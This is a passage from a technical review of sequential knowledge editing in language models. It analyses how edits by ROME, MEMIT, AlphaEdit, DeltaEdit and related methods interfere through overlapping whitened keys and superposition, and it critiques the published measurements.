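| Step | Change in fact 1 | Change in fact 2 | Change in fact 3 |
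|---|---|---|---|
| Shift fact 1 by +3 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Repair fact 2 by +1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Repair fact 1 by +0.75 | 3 | −0.375 | −2.625 |

The first edit changes fact 1 as intended but moves the other two facts by −1.5 each. Restoring fact 2 takes a shift of +1.5, which moves each of the other facts by half as much in the opposite direction. Fact 1 loses a quarter of its edit, and fact 3, which was not meant to change, moves further from its original value. The sum of the squared errors rises from 4.5 to 5.625.

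Going back and forth between facts 1 and 2 would eventually satisfy both, but fact 3 would end up at −3. The three keys add up to zero, so the changes in their outputs must also add up to zero for any matrix, and no linear editor can produce the changes 3, 0 and 0. The best least-squares compromise is 2, −1 and −1, which leaves every fact off by one.

### Why some interference is unavoidable

The example has three keys in two dimensions, and a similar limit applies whenever keys outnumber dimensions. Let K hold N keys with d entries each, and let C = KKᵀ. Adding up the squared leaks from one edit to all the keys gives

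Σⱼ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)² = kᵢᵀC⁻¹(Σⱼ kⱼkⱼᵀ)C⁻¹kᵢ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)².

The sum in the brackets is C itself, which cancels one of the inverses. The top becomes kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, so the whole expression is 1/(kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

The N numbers kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ add up to d, because their sum is the trace of C⁻¹KKᵀ, the d-by-d identity matrix. If the numbers are equal, each is d/N and the squared leaks from each edit add up to N/d. If they are unequal, some edits disturb less and others more, but the average sum over all N edits is higher than N/d. In the three-key example, N/d is 3/2, which matches 1 + 0.25 + 0.25. The 1 comes from the edited fact itself, so the other facts account for N/d − 1.

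If a million keys shared 10,000 dimensions evenly, their squared leaks would total 99. Spread over a million facts, that total gives a typical p of about 0.01. The same total could also come from 99 facts that each receive the entire shift while the rest receive nothing. Researchers have to measure the distribution in real models because counting keys and dimensions gives only the total.

No update rule that changes only this matrix can go below this limit. ROME's update already minimizes the total squared change over the keys in C, so any other rule that produces the same δ causes at least as much total change.

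*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for keys of length one without whitening. For n keys in d dimensions, the squared overlaps between one key and all the others add up to at least n/d − 1 on average. This minimum is 3.0 for the paper's simulations, which used 4,096 keys in 1,024 dimensions. Keys in random directions gave a mean squared disturbance of 4.0, while keys grouped into 64 artificial topics gave 17.3. Subtracting the grouped keys' common average reduced their disturbance to 10.2.

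Keys that are close together don't necessarily interfere. If N equals d and the keys are linearly independent, p is zero between every pair of different keys, even if the original keys nearly coincide. For example, two keys 10 degrees apart in a plane become perpendicular after whitening with their own C. In practice, editors estimate C from ordinary text, which contains far more than the facts being edited, and the whitened keys of two facts need not be perpendicular. Superposition here therefore has to mean overlap between whitened keys, and Hu and colleagues equate lossless editing with its absence.

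### How fast interference grows

Hu and colleagues write that when keys overlap, interference will "accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity", but their derivation doesn't establish that the growth is linear. The argument below is inferred from their formula and isn't a result they report.

Call the displacement of one unedited fact D, and write pᵢ for its overlap with edit i. The squared length of D is

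‖D‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ²‖δᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ₗ pᵢpₗ(δᵢ · δₗ).

The first sum has n nonnegative terms, while the second has about n² terms that can be positive or negative. If the overlaps average zero and the shifts are independent of them and of one another, the terms in the second sum cancel on average, so ‖D‖² grows in proportion to n and ‖D‖ grows like √n.

Displacement grows linearly only if the second sum stays positive and large, so the leaks must keep pushing in the same direction. That requires both aligned shifts and overlaps that don't cancel. Identical shifts with overlaps of random sign would still give √n growth. If every shift has length 1 and every leak is 1%, 10,000 edits would displace a fact by about 1 when the leaks have random signs, which is as much as a deliberate edit, and by 100 when they all push the same way.

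Both kinds of growth are unbounded if the shifts don't shrink, so Hu and colleagues could be right about the eventual outcome even if they are wrong about the rate. As evidence, they cite a run in which ROME repeatedly edited GPT-J and the model's confidence in unrelated facts gradually fell until it forgot them. But confidence doesn't measure displacement, so the run doesn't show which rate is correct.

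Simpler memories do show the slower rate. Abdulla and colleagues stored up to 4,096 random associations as a sum of outer products, without a trained model. Increasing the number of associations sixteenfold, from 256 to 4,096, raised the mean squared disturbance from 0.25 to 4.00, which made the disturbance four times as long. With the topic-based keys, the mean squared disturbance grew at nearly the same rate, from 1.13 to 17.30. The values were independent in both cases. When values are aligned, their general upper bound is much looser and allows the disturbance's length to grow linearly with the number of associations.

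*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives the ratio of noise to signal as about N/d and describes the noise as growing linearly. Signal-to-noise ratios usually compare squared sizes, and if the squared size of the noise grows like N, its length grows like √N. Part of the disagreement over rates may therefore come from whether people measure the noise by its length or by its squared length.

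A displacement also has to point toward a particular wrong answer to change the result. With 4,096 random keys (n) in 1,024 dimensions (d), the disturbance in the simulations by Abdulla and colleagues was about twice as long as the stored value, yet looking up the nearest value gave the right item every time. Even a long random vector barely favors any one wrong answer in a high-dimensional space. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) calculates that for random keys and values the score of each candidate answer fluctuates by about √n/d, which is only 0.06 for these numbers. Aligned shifts are therefore dangerous both because they add up faster and because they point toward an answer that many edits share.

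Many CounterFact edits have similar objects, such as languages or cities, so their shifts should be somewhat aligned. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes much of forgetting to a mean direction that raw updates share, which makes even unrelated edits interfere. Its normalization step removes that direction. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) finds that the coordinates each update changes most vary among early edits, but later edits keep returning to a small, stable subset. Even edits far apart in the sequence overlap in these coordinates. These results are for editors other than ROME, so they make aligned shifts plausible for ROME but don't measure them.

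### Superimposed noise

A query about one edited fact can also activate other edits. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bases its account on this effect. In its example, an editor has set Tanya Lopert's mother tongue to English, Michel Denisot's to Russian and Jean Auguste's to Dutch. A question about Lopert activates all three edits to some degree, and the model answers "Russian" instead of "English".

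Cao and colleagues write a single-fact update as Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ. The influence vector αᵢ is what the edit adds to the output, and the activation vector βᵢ determines how strongly a key triggers it, since Δᵢk = (kᵀβᵢ)αᵢ. For ROME, αᵢ is the value shift δᵢ and kⱼᵀβᵢ is p(kᵢ, kⱼ), so the total effect of all edits on a query is the sum that Hu and colleagues derived. The notation makes it easy to include other editors, which mostly differ in β. For one MEMIT edit in one layer, kⱼᵀβᵢ is p(kᵢ, kⱼ) times s/(1 + s), the factor by which MEMIT shrinks the edit itself.

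They then define the superimposed noise of edit e as

noiseₑ = ‖Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²,

the squared length of everything the edits add for this key, minus what edit e alone adds. Expanding the square gives a sum of products (kₑᵀβᵢ)(αᵢ · αⱼ)(βⱼᵀkₑ) over all pairs of edits except e with itself. Noise can thus fall in two ways: a query can trigger fewer unrelated edits, or the edits it does trigger can have less in common.

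In the three-key example, this quantity differs from the error. After the repair of fact 2, fact 1 has moved by 2.25 instead of the intended 3. Its noise is 2.25² − 3², or about −3.9, even though it has lost part of its edit. Fact 2 is on target, but its noise is −2.25 because the definition also counts the earlier leak that the repair corrected. The measure is better read as a sign that edits are not independent than as the amount of damage they do.

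To test whether average noise tracks damage in practice, Cao and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B. Edit success fell as average noise rose, and fell sharply once noise passed a certain level. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, gives figures for the last edited layer of Llama-3-8B. The activation columns show the average of kⱼᵀβᵢ over pairs of different edits.

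| Edits | Noise, MEMIT | Average activation, MEMIT | Average activation, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.0215 | 0.0100 |
| 500 | 2,780.7 | 0.0323 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000 | 20,369.8 | 0.2001 | 0.0044 |
| 2,000 | 73,090.2 | 0.3961 | 0.0030 |
| 3,000 | 111,939.2 | 0.4809 | 0.0023 |

Noise is a squared length, so it should grow in proportion to n if displacement grows like √n, and like n² if displacement grows linearly. Between 200 and 500 edits, MEMIT's noise rose about 1,550-fold, far more than the roughly sixfold increase that even perfectly aligned shifts of constant size would produce. The shifts must have become much longer, or the keys must have changed. Between 2,000 and 3,000 edits, noise rose by a factor of 1.53, close to the 1.5 expected if displacement grows like √n, but the model was probably already ruined by then. At 3,000 edits, its success rate was zero on the stricter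 CounterFact measure, which requires the new object to be the model's top prediction.

The activation figures suggest that the keys changed. MEMIT calculates β from the edit's own key and a fixed matrix, so the average should stay about level in a random sequence, but it rose 22-fold. The most likely reason is that edits to layers 4 to 7 altered the keys reaching layer 8, making them larger or more alike. If so, this run violates the assumption behind Hu and colleagues' derivation, and interference was causing further interference. An average of 0.48 is also far from the zero mean that √n growth requires.

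AlphaEdit triggers unrelated edits much less. It confines β to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses and accounts for the keys of earlier edits when calculating β. Its average activation fell as edits accumulated, but the number of edits rose faster, so the product of the two, the total activation per query, grew from about 2 at 200 edits to about 7 at 3,000. Its success rate still dropped. Cao and colleagues concluded that controlling β isn't enough and examined the influence vectors next.

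### DeltaEdit: keeping the shifts apart

DeltaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's formula for β and changes how the editor finds α. *O-Edit* (2024) used a similar idea earlier. It trains the value of each new edit so that the edit's update overlaps less with earlier updates, or removes the overlap afterwards.

Before each edit, DeltaEdit adds up all earlier updates and applies the total to the new key. It then checks whether the squared length of the result is more than η standard deviations above a running average for recent edits. If it is, DeltaEdit uses a singular value decomposition of the summed updates to find the output directions that earlier edits have used, and removes the part of α that lies along them after every step of gradient descent. Below that threshold, it trains α as usual. The value of η is 3 for GPT-2 XL and 1.5 for Llama-3-8B.

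An editor that blocked every direction it had used would soon have none left, so DeltaEdit blocks at most three-quarters of all directions. GPT-2 XL's value vectors have 1,600 entries, which makes the cap 1,200 directions. A run of 3,000 edits can exceed that cap, and new shifts can then overlap with some old ones again.

Making the shifts perpendicular also doesn't stop an edit from disturbing other facts. Editing fact i still moves fact j by (kⱼᵀβᵢ)αᵢ, however different the two shifts are. But perpendicular disturbances can't accumulate in the same direction, so their squared lengths add, as they do for independent shifts. DeltaEdit therefore guards against the linear growth in the displacement formula but not the √n growth.

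The results after 3,000 edits are below. The CounterFact scores use the stricter measure.

| Model and editor | CounterFact: success / generalization / locality | ZsRE: success / generalization / locality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 85.9 / 46.2 / 53.2 | 93.2 / 85.0 / 23.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, DeltaEdit | 93.8 / 54.4 / 53.3 | 95.3 / 88.5 / 25.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 77.1 / 53.9 / 17.6 | 94.5 / 91.5 / 29.8 |
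| Llama-3-8B, DeltaEdit | 93.9 / 56.5 / 34.2 | 94.9 / 91.2 / 30.1 |

The 16.8% improvement that Cao and colleagues report is a gain of 16.8 percentage points in CounterFact success on Llama-3-8B, where locality also nearly doubled. On ZsRE the two editors perform almost equally, which they attribute to the dataset's objects being less alike. That fits the theory well, since shifts toward unrelated answers should already be less aligned, leaving DeltaEdit less to fix. But this is an explanation after the fact, and the two datasets differ in other ways too.

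Noise and success are less closely linked in GPT-2 XL, where DeltaEdit reduced noise only modestly but raised success by almost eight points. Either small reductions have a large effect near the point where success begins to drop, or the restriction also helps in a way that the noise measure doesn't capture. Restricting α can change the length of a shift as well as its direction, and the comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't separate the two effects.

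The preprint also tests general ability on six language tasks. On CoLA, MMLU, NLI and RTE, Llama-3-8B stayed closer to its original scores with DeltaEdit than with AlphaEdit, and on MRPC its score moved by at most 0.054. Interference could contribute to these score changes, because the displacement formula holds for any key, including those produced when a model reads an exam question.

In GPT-2 XL, lowering η from 2.5 to 2 made the restriction apply more often, which improved locality but clearly reduced generalization. An edit that must avoid the directions of all earlier edits has fewer ways to produce the intended answer.

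*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also targets the overlap between value shifts, but without keeping a record of past edits. It shows that the inner product of two update matrices equals the inner product of their value shifts times a factor that depends only on the keys. Its method, STO, penalizes the sum of the absolute entries of each shift. This pushes the less important entries toward zero, so two shifts are less likely to have nonzero entries in the same positions. Across 500,000 pairs of CounterFact edits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average size of the inner product fell from 541 to 251, while the loss on the new answers rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161.

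With 2,000 edits, free-form accuracy on the edited facts rose from 92.3% with MEMIT to 99.9%, and the model's predictions on unrelated prompts changed much less. The edits were all made in one batch, so this shows that less overlap helps edits coexist, but not that it slows decline over a sequence of edits. Inner products also shrink when the shifts get shorter. Chen and colleagues found that the largest entries kept their size, which is evidence against uniform shrinking, but they don't report the angles between shifts.

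*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) accepts that DeltaEdit reduces interference between edits but disputes that this is the main problem. It objects that DeltaEdit protects only the directions of past edits, while even unrelated edits can damage the structure of the pretrained matrix. Its own method, REVIVE, protects the matrix's dominant singular directions. In the 3,000-edit setting on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit with REVIVE scored 93.5 for generalization to paraphrases on CounterFact under the looser measure, against 83.2 for DeltaEdit. DeltaEdit, which separates the shifts made by different edits, scored higher on locality, at 78.7 against 64.4. It therefore better preserved neighboring facts, where leakage between similar keys should be strongest.

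## Is superposition the cause? Measurements and tests

Under the displacement formula, an edit disturbs another fact only if their whitened keys overlap. Hu and colleagues measured these overlaps in real models, found them in every layer, and concluded that superposition is "the fundamental reason for the failure in lifelong editing".

### Measuring the overlaps

They drew 128 CounterFact facts at random from those that all their models complete correctly. For each fact, they recorded the key at the last token of the subject in every layer. They estimated C from Wikipedia text and calculated the overlap p for every pair of different facts in both directions, which gives 16,256 values per layer. The distribution of these values was already stable with fewer than 128 facts.

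The eleven models were GPT-J, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Llama-2, three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of models released for research. In all of them, the overlaps had a heavy-tailed distribution: most were close to zero and the average was about zero, but a few were very large. Hu and colleagues measured the distribution's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and rare extreme values raise it.

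Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues interpret higher kurtosis as weaker superposition. On this reading, larger models have more room to store facts in directions closer to right angles, and the researchers suggest this also helps explain why larger models are more capable. The Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to differences in architecture.

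Hu and colleagues also compared the angles between keys in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After whitening, the angles clustered around 90 degrees with a long tail. The angles between the raw keys did not cluster this way. They conclude that models tend to store facts at right angles but lack the capacity to do so fully.

However, whitening alone would produce much of this pattern. It makes the average squared component of a key equal to 1 in every direction, so the squared length of a key with d entries averages d. The cosine of the angle between two unrelated keys is then typically about 1/√d. In Llama-2-7B, where keys have 11,008 entries, that is about 0.01, or half a degree from a right angle. This would hold for keys from ordinary text regardless of how the model stores facts. The tail is more informative because it contains the pairs that stay close together even after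 whitening.

### The case for a fundamental cause

The argument for superposition is strongest for ROME, where every effect of an edit on another fact's value is p times δ. Even an enormous value shift does nothing to a fact with no overlap (p = 0), so oversized updates or a growing matrix can damage other facts only where there is overlap. Hu and colleagues found overlap in every layer of every model they examined. Lossless editing is therefore impossible in these models, and if the side effects keep adding up, enough edits will ruin any of them.

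This is a good argument that overlap is necessary for the damage. But the same overlaps were present at the first edit, which did little harm, and they are present with editors that work for ten times as many edits as ROME. To explain why one run fails after 100 edits and another after 10,000, we also need to know the size and direction of the shifts and whether the keys change during the run. In the DeltaEdit experiments, unrelated edits triggered one another less and less under AlphaEdit, but its success rate still fell.

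Hu and colleagues test the link between superposition and forgetting only in their ROME run on GPT-J, and nearly every theory of decline predicts that run's outcome. Two sharper tests are possible, but they report neither. The first would rank unrelated facts by their overlap with the planned edits before editing, then check whether the model forgets those with the most overlap first. The second would compare two sets of edits with equally long value shifts, one with high overlaps and one with low overlaps.

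### Why kurtosis is a poor measure of interference

Multiplying every p by ten would make every leak ten times as large but leave kurtosis unchanged, because the scale cancels. Kurtosis can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose every overlap in one model is 0.01 in size, half positive and half negative, while in another model 99% of overlaps are zero and the rest are 1 or −1. Kurtosis is 1 in the first model and 100 in the second, so by Hu and colleagues' reading the second has weaker superposition. But its mean squared overlap, which sets the damage when leaks don't line up, is 100 times larger.

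GPT-J resembles the second model. The table below is calculated from the 20 largest overlaps that Hu and colleagues list for the first layer (layer 0) of four models.

| Model | 14th largest p | 15th largest p | 20th largest p | Sum of the 20 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 13.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 13.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 13.5 |
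| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 14.1 |

The larger models have fewer medium-sized overlaps, which partly supports the scaling claim. But the largest overlaps don't shrink, and the sum of squares barely changes. GPT-J has 14 overlaps of 1.00 (seven pairs of facts, each counted in both directions). If all its other overlaps were 0.01, these 14 would account for 90% of the total squared overlap and raise kurtosis to about 930. Its high kurtosis could therefore come mainly from a few pairs that overlap completely.

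Greater width alone would also reduce the typical overlap. By the 1/√d estimate, it should fall from about 0.018 in GPT-2 Small, whose keys have 3,072 entries, to about 0.01 in Llama-2-7B. Larger models would then have less interference per pair, but that isn't evidence that they organize their knowledge better. Larger models also don't reliably withstand more edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that MEMIT broke GPT-J much sooner than the smaller GPT-2 XL.

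### Pairs that share a last token

Hu and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest overlaps are closely related in meaning. In GPT-J's layer 0, the overlap p is 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. They infer that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1" also have an overlap of 1.00, even though the products come from different companies.

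A simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token. In each layer of GPT-J, attention and the feed-forward module run in parallel on the same input, and information about word order enters only through attention. The first feed-forward module therefore receives only the current token's embedding, so two names that end in the same token have identical layer-0 keys, whatever tokens came before.

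All seven pairs fit this explanation. Three have the same final word (Afghanistan, Croatia and Washington), and the others are Ulyanov and Nekrasov, Trabaud and Rambaud, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, and the two operating systems ending in ".1". GPT-J's tokenizer splits uncommon names into pieces, so the matching endings make a shared last token likely, though they don't prove it. The overlap values also support this explanation. For p to be 1 in both directions, the two whitened keys must be the same vector, and the highest overlap below these seven pairs is only 0.13. The next pairs are Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000, and Final Fantasy X with the Honda CBX, which have similar endings but little else in common.

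In GPT-2, attention runs before the feed-forward module, so even the first key can reflect earlier tokens. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky still overlap heavily there, but no longer completely. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap is 0.98 in one direction and 0.87 in the other. The only pair with an overlap of 1.00 in all three GPT-2 models is two facts about the University of Washington. Both prompts begin with the university's name, so the model computes the key from the same text.

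We can therefore learn little from layer 0 about interference during editing. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where attention may already have combined the parts of a name. Hu and colleagues did measure overlaps in those layers, but they list example pairs only for layer 0. Shared tokens may also partly explain why kurtosis is higher in early layers.

### Overlapping keys without superposed features

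Hu and colleagues call facts superposed when their whitened keys overlap, which ties superposition to interference by definition. Shi and colleagues instead adopt a definition based on overlap between the directions of different features. A key usually contains many features, so two keys can overlap simply because both facts involve the same feature.

Suppose a layer has ten dimensions and ten features in perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition. Each fact's key combines two features, such as "Russian" and "poet", and there is one fact for each of the 45 possible pairs. Calculating C from these 45 keys gives p = 0.44 for two facts that share a feature and p = −0.125 for two that share none. Editing the fact about the Russian poet would therefore shift the facts about every other Russian and every other poet by 44% as much as the edited fact. The keys must overlap even without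 superposition, because there are more facts than dimensions.

The remedy depends on the source of the interference. If it comes from neurons or directions that mix unrelated features, an editor that separates the features should cause much less damage. If it comes from features that facts actually share, even perfect separation would leave much of the interference. Three editing methods try some form of separation, and their results give indirect evidence about which explanation is right.

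### AdaEdit: less similar and sparser updates

Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, use "entanglement" to mean a high cosine similarity between the vectors that encode different edits. They computed these vectors for 500 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B in three ways: from the layer's whole output, from attention alone, and from the feed-forward module alone. The feed-forward vectors were the least similar to one another. They were also much shorter than the attention vectors, so any benefit from using them could come from smaller updates as well as less overlap.

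Li and Chu also found that many entries in MEMIT's updates are unnecessary. Setting 80% of an update's entries to zero, either at random or starting with the smallest, didn't hurt overall editing performance, but it slowed the decline over a sequence of edits only slightly. Their next version, which worked better, splits the update into singular vectors, which are pairs of input and output directions, and keeps only the strongest pairs. It then zeroes the small entries of each vector, restores the vector's original length and rebuilds the update.

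The full method, AdaEdit, combines this step with the feed-forward vectors. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, made one at a time, it scored 97.3 for edit success, 91.2 for generalization and 68.2 for locality. MEMIT scored 27.5, 13.7 and 14.1. After 5,000 edits, the model edited with AdaEdit scored 66.2% on MMLU, down from 69.3% before editing, while the model edited with MEMIT scored zero.

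AlphaEdit did almost as well with neither change, at 97.2, 90.9 and 68.5. A second table in the paper gives AlphaEdit 96.4, 91.6 and 67.5 for what appears to be the same experiment, so the two methods differ by less than the two reports of AlphaEdit do. On MMLU, AlphaEdit scored 65.2%. Sparse, less similar updates may be one way to get these results, but they aren't necessary. Li and Chu also don't test the finished method with either part removed, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

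AdaEdit makes updates sparse in the entries of a vector, but features in superposition don't correspond to single entries. An update that changes fewer neurons can still affect every feature those neurons help represent, so we would learn little about polysemantic neurons even from a clear win for AdaEdit.

### DiKE: separating facts about one subject

An edit that changes the president of the United States should not change the country's capital. Both facts have the same subject, so their keys are nearly identical and p is close to 1. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with each of several editors and found that the edits damaged other facts about the same subject much more than facts about unrelated subjects.

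Their method, DiKE, trains a small network to split the subject's vector into a part related to the edited fact and an unrelated part. One training objective pushes the two parts apart, another makes each part sufficient to predict its own facts, and a third makes it possible to rebuild the original vector from both. The training data consist of 4,722 facts about 1,784 subjects. After training, the same network serves for every edit. DiKE looks for the new answer by adjusting only the related part, then changes the weights by

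ΔW = (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹ ΔW_MEMIT,

where ΔW_MEMIT is MEMIT's formula applied to the new target value, I is the identity matrix, and W₃ is the learned matrix that extracts the unrelated part from the subject's vector. If W₃ stretches some output direction by a factor s, DiKE shrinks the value shift along it to 1/(1 + s²) of its size. A direction with s = 3, for example, keeps only a tenth of the shift. This leaves the overlap p as it was and instead turns δ away from directions that carry the subject's other facts.

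To test it, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called FINE-KED with 3,085 edits, each paired with another fact about the same subject. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still gave the correct answer for that other fact. "MEMIT with constraints" is a version of MEMIT that receives three additional facts to preserve for every edit.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
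|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.8 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
| ROME | 49.5 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| MEMIT with constraints | 49.8 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| DiKE | 55.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

On Llama-3-8B, DiKE avoided nearly half of the loss MEMIT caused, and its edits succeeded 99.1% of the time. The constrained version of MEMIT avoided about a quarter of the loss, so naming more facts to preserve doesn't explain all of DiKE's gain. DiKE also did better than MEMIT on subjects and relations absent from its training data. When Zhang and colleagues edited the original vector instead of the separated part, preservation fell substantially. That ablation makes DiKE the most direct of the three tests of whether separation helps.

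The DiKE experiments test a different kind of entanglement from polysemantic neurons. The president and the capital get mixed up because the matrix receives the same key for both, which would happen even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction. The benefit was small for facts about other subjects, where overlap between different keys matters. On CounterFact's neighboring facts, Llama-3-8B scored 82.8 with DiKE and 80.9 with MEMIT. Zhang and colleagues tested single edits and batches of up to eight edits to one subject, so these results don't show whether DiKE slows the decline over thousands of edits.

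### SCAN: editing sparse features

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) targets polysemantic neurons directly. It attributes collapse to methods that change a whole dense matrix when only a small part of it matters for the fact. Its editor uses a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce a feed-forward module's output with only a few features active at a time, each ideally standing for one concept. The transcoders have many more features than the model has dimensions, from 16,384 per layer for Gemma2-2B to 163,840 for Qwen3-8B.

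For each edit, SCAN estimates how strongly the active features influence one another and the old answer, and discards the weak connections. It selects the remaining features that are active at the subject's last token, then uses gradient descent to change their output vectors until the model gives the new answer. SCAN leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the changed vectors and adds the difference they make to the model's activity when a later prompt resembles the edited one.

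SCAN checks whether a prompt is similar enough by comparing its features with those stored for the edit. It calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number of distinct features across both, and switches the edit on if the result is above 0.25. Two sets of ten features must therefore share at least five, because sharing four would give 4/16, which is exactly 0.25.

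The table shows success, generalization and locality on CounterFact after 1,000 edits. GRACE and MELO also leave the original weights unchanged, but neither uses sparse features.

| Editor | Changes original weights | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Yes | 9.3 / 5.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | Yes | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 | 97.7 / 39.6 / 45.9 |
| GRACE | No | 100 / 0.7 / 100 | 100 / 1.0 / 99.8 |
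| MELO | No | 88.0 / 32.5 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 59.7 / 48.1 |
| SCAN | No | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 | 100 / 86.7 / 95.1 |

SCAN also preserved the models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and four other benchmarks through 3,000 edits. With MEMIT and RECT, accuracy fell toward zero after 2,000 edits. The MEMIT and AlphaEdit runs estimated C from only 3,000 text samples, which may have made these two editors look worse than they are.

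These are very good results for an editor, but they don't show that sparsity prevents collapse. If an MMLU question doesn't activate any stored edit, the model answers exactly as it did before editing. Any editor that leaves the original weights unchanged and reliably activates edits only when they are relevant would therefore preserve the model's MMLU score, however dense the edits were. GRACE, for example, has almost perfect locality without sparse features.

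SCAN's advantage over GRACE is that it recognizes paraphrases, which depends on the switch. In a separate check on Qwen3-8B, the features at the subject's last token matched 99.2% of paraphrases to their edit and rejected 93.1% of neighboring prompts. The model's generalization and locality scores were 98.3 and 93.0. For Gemma2-2B, the switch rejected 92.1% of neighbors, and locality was 92.0. Locality errors were thus about as common as false alarms by the switch. The effect of sparsity could be isolated by putting dense edits behind the same switch, or by leaving sparse edits on all the time and checking whether general ability survives. Liu and colleagues report neither test.

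One of their examples also shows how interference can arise without polysemantic features. Two prompts with the answer "Dutch", one about the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and the other about the native language of Arend Lijphart, activated the same two features, one in layer 19 and one in layer 24. The tokens most closely tied to these features were names of languages, such as Spanish and Korean. Each feature seems to represent a single concept, yet changing it to edit the answer for Stieltjes could also change the answer for Lijphart. SCAN avoids such features by selecting only those that are active at the subject's last token.

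### Comparing features before and after many edits

A more direct test would track a model's features over a long run of edits. None of the studies above does this, but the method Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* could be adapted for it. They studied pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero so that it needs less computation to run. To find features in three small language models before and after pruning, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activity vector as a sum of a few learned directions. They then counted how many directions from each original model had a close counterpart in the pruned one. Two directions counted as counterparts if each was the other's best match and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

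When pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, choosing the smallest, 52% of the features still had a counterpart. The figure was 67% when the same share was removed with Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input is. Rarely active features survived much more often than common ones. With the smallest weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

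These numbers are hard to interpret because sparse autoencoders are unstable. When Borobia and colleagues trained two on the same model from different random starting points, only 1% to 4% of the features matched. When comparing models, they used the same starting point as the reference, so directions that barely move during training will match even if the model has changed. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values can still score well on several standard tests. Rare features receive fewer training updates, so part of their apparent resilience might come from the shared starting point.

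An editing experiment could avoid the matching problem by keeping one set of features fixed. Borobia and colleagues also did this, with public autoencoders trained on the original models. For Gemma 3 1B, the variance that the autoencoder failed to reproduce rose only from 1.1% to 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights. The same approach would work after 100, 500 and 1,000 edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Random changes of the same size would control for general damage.

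The experiment would need one autoencoder for the keys that enter the edited matrix, where p is defined, and another for a later layer, where the damage would appear. Borobia and colleagues used only a middle layer's output, which wouldn't separate the cause from its effects. The first autoencoder would show whether each unedited fact's key overlaps with the edited keys because they share features or because different features have overlapping directions.

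If superposition causes the decline, edits should damage facts whose feature directions overlap with theirs, even when the facts and edits share no features. If shared features matter more, those facts should mostly survive, and making features less polysemantic would do little to slow the decline. Restoring the disturbed features in the later layer to their original activity would then test whether they caused the errors. This test matters because, in the pruning study, the features that survived best affected the model's output no more than those that survived worst.

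## Protecting existing knowledge by restricting the directions of an edit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to protect existing facts by confining each update to directions that their keys hardly use. This lets it drop the old facts from the objective, whereas MEMIT minimizes the errors on old and new facts together and so has to trade one against the other. If edits harmed a model only by changing the values of existing facts, an editor that avoided those facts' keys could keep making edits indefinitely.

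### How AlphaEdit chooses its directions

The columns of K₀ are keys from ordinary text. A direction x is unused if it is perpendicular to all of them, so that xᵀK₀ = 0. These directions make up the null space of K₀ (strictly, its left null space). An update whose rows all lie in this space does not change the output for any key in K₀, however large the update is.

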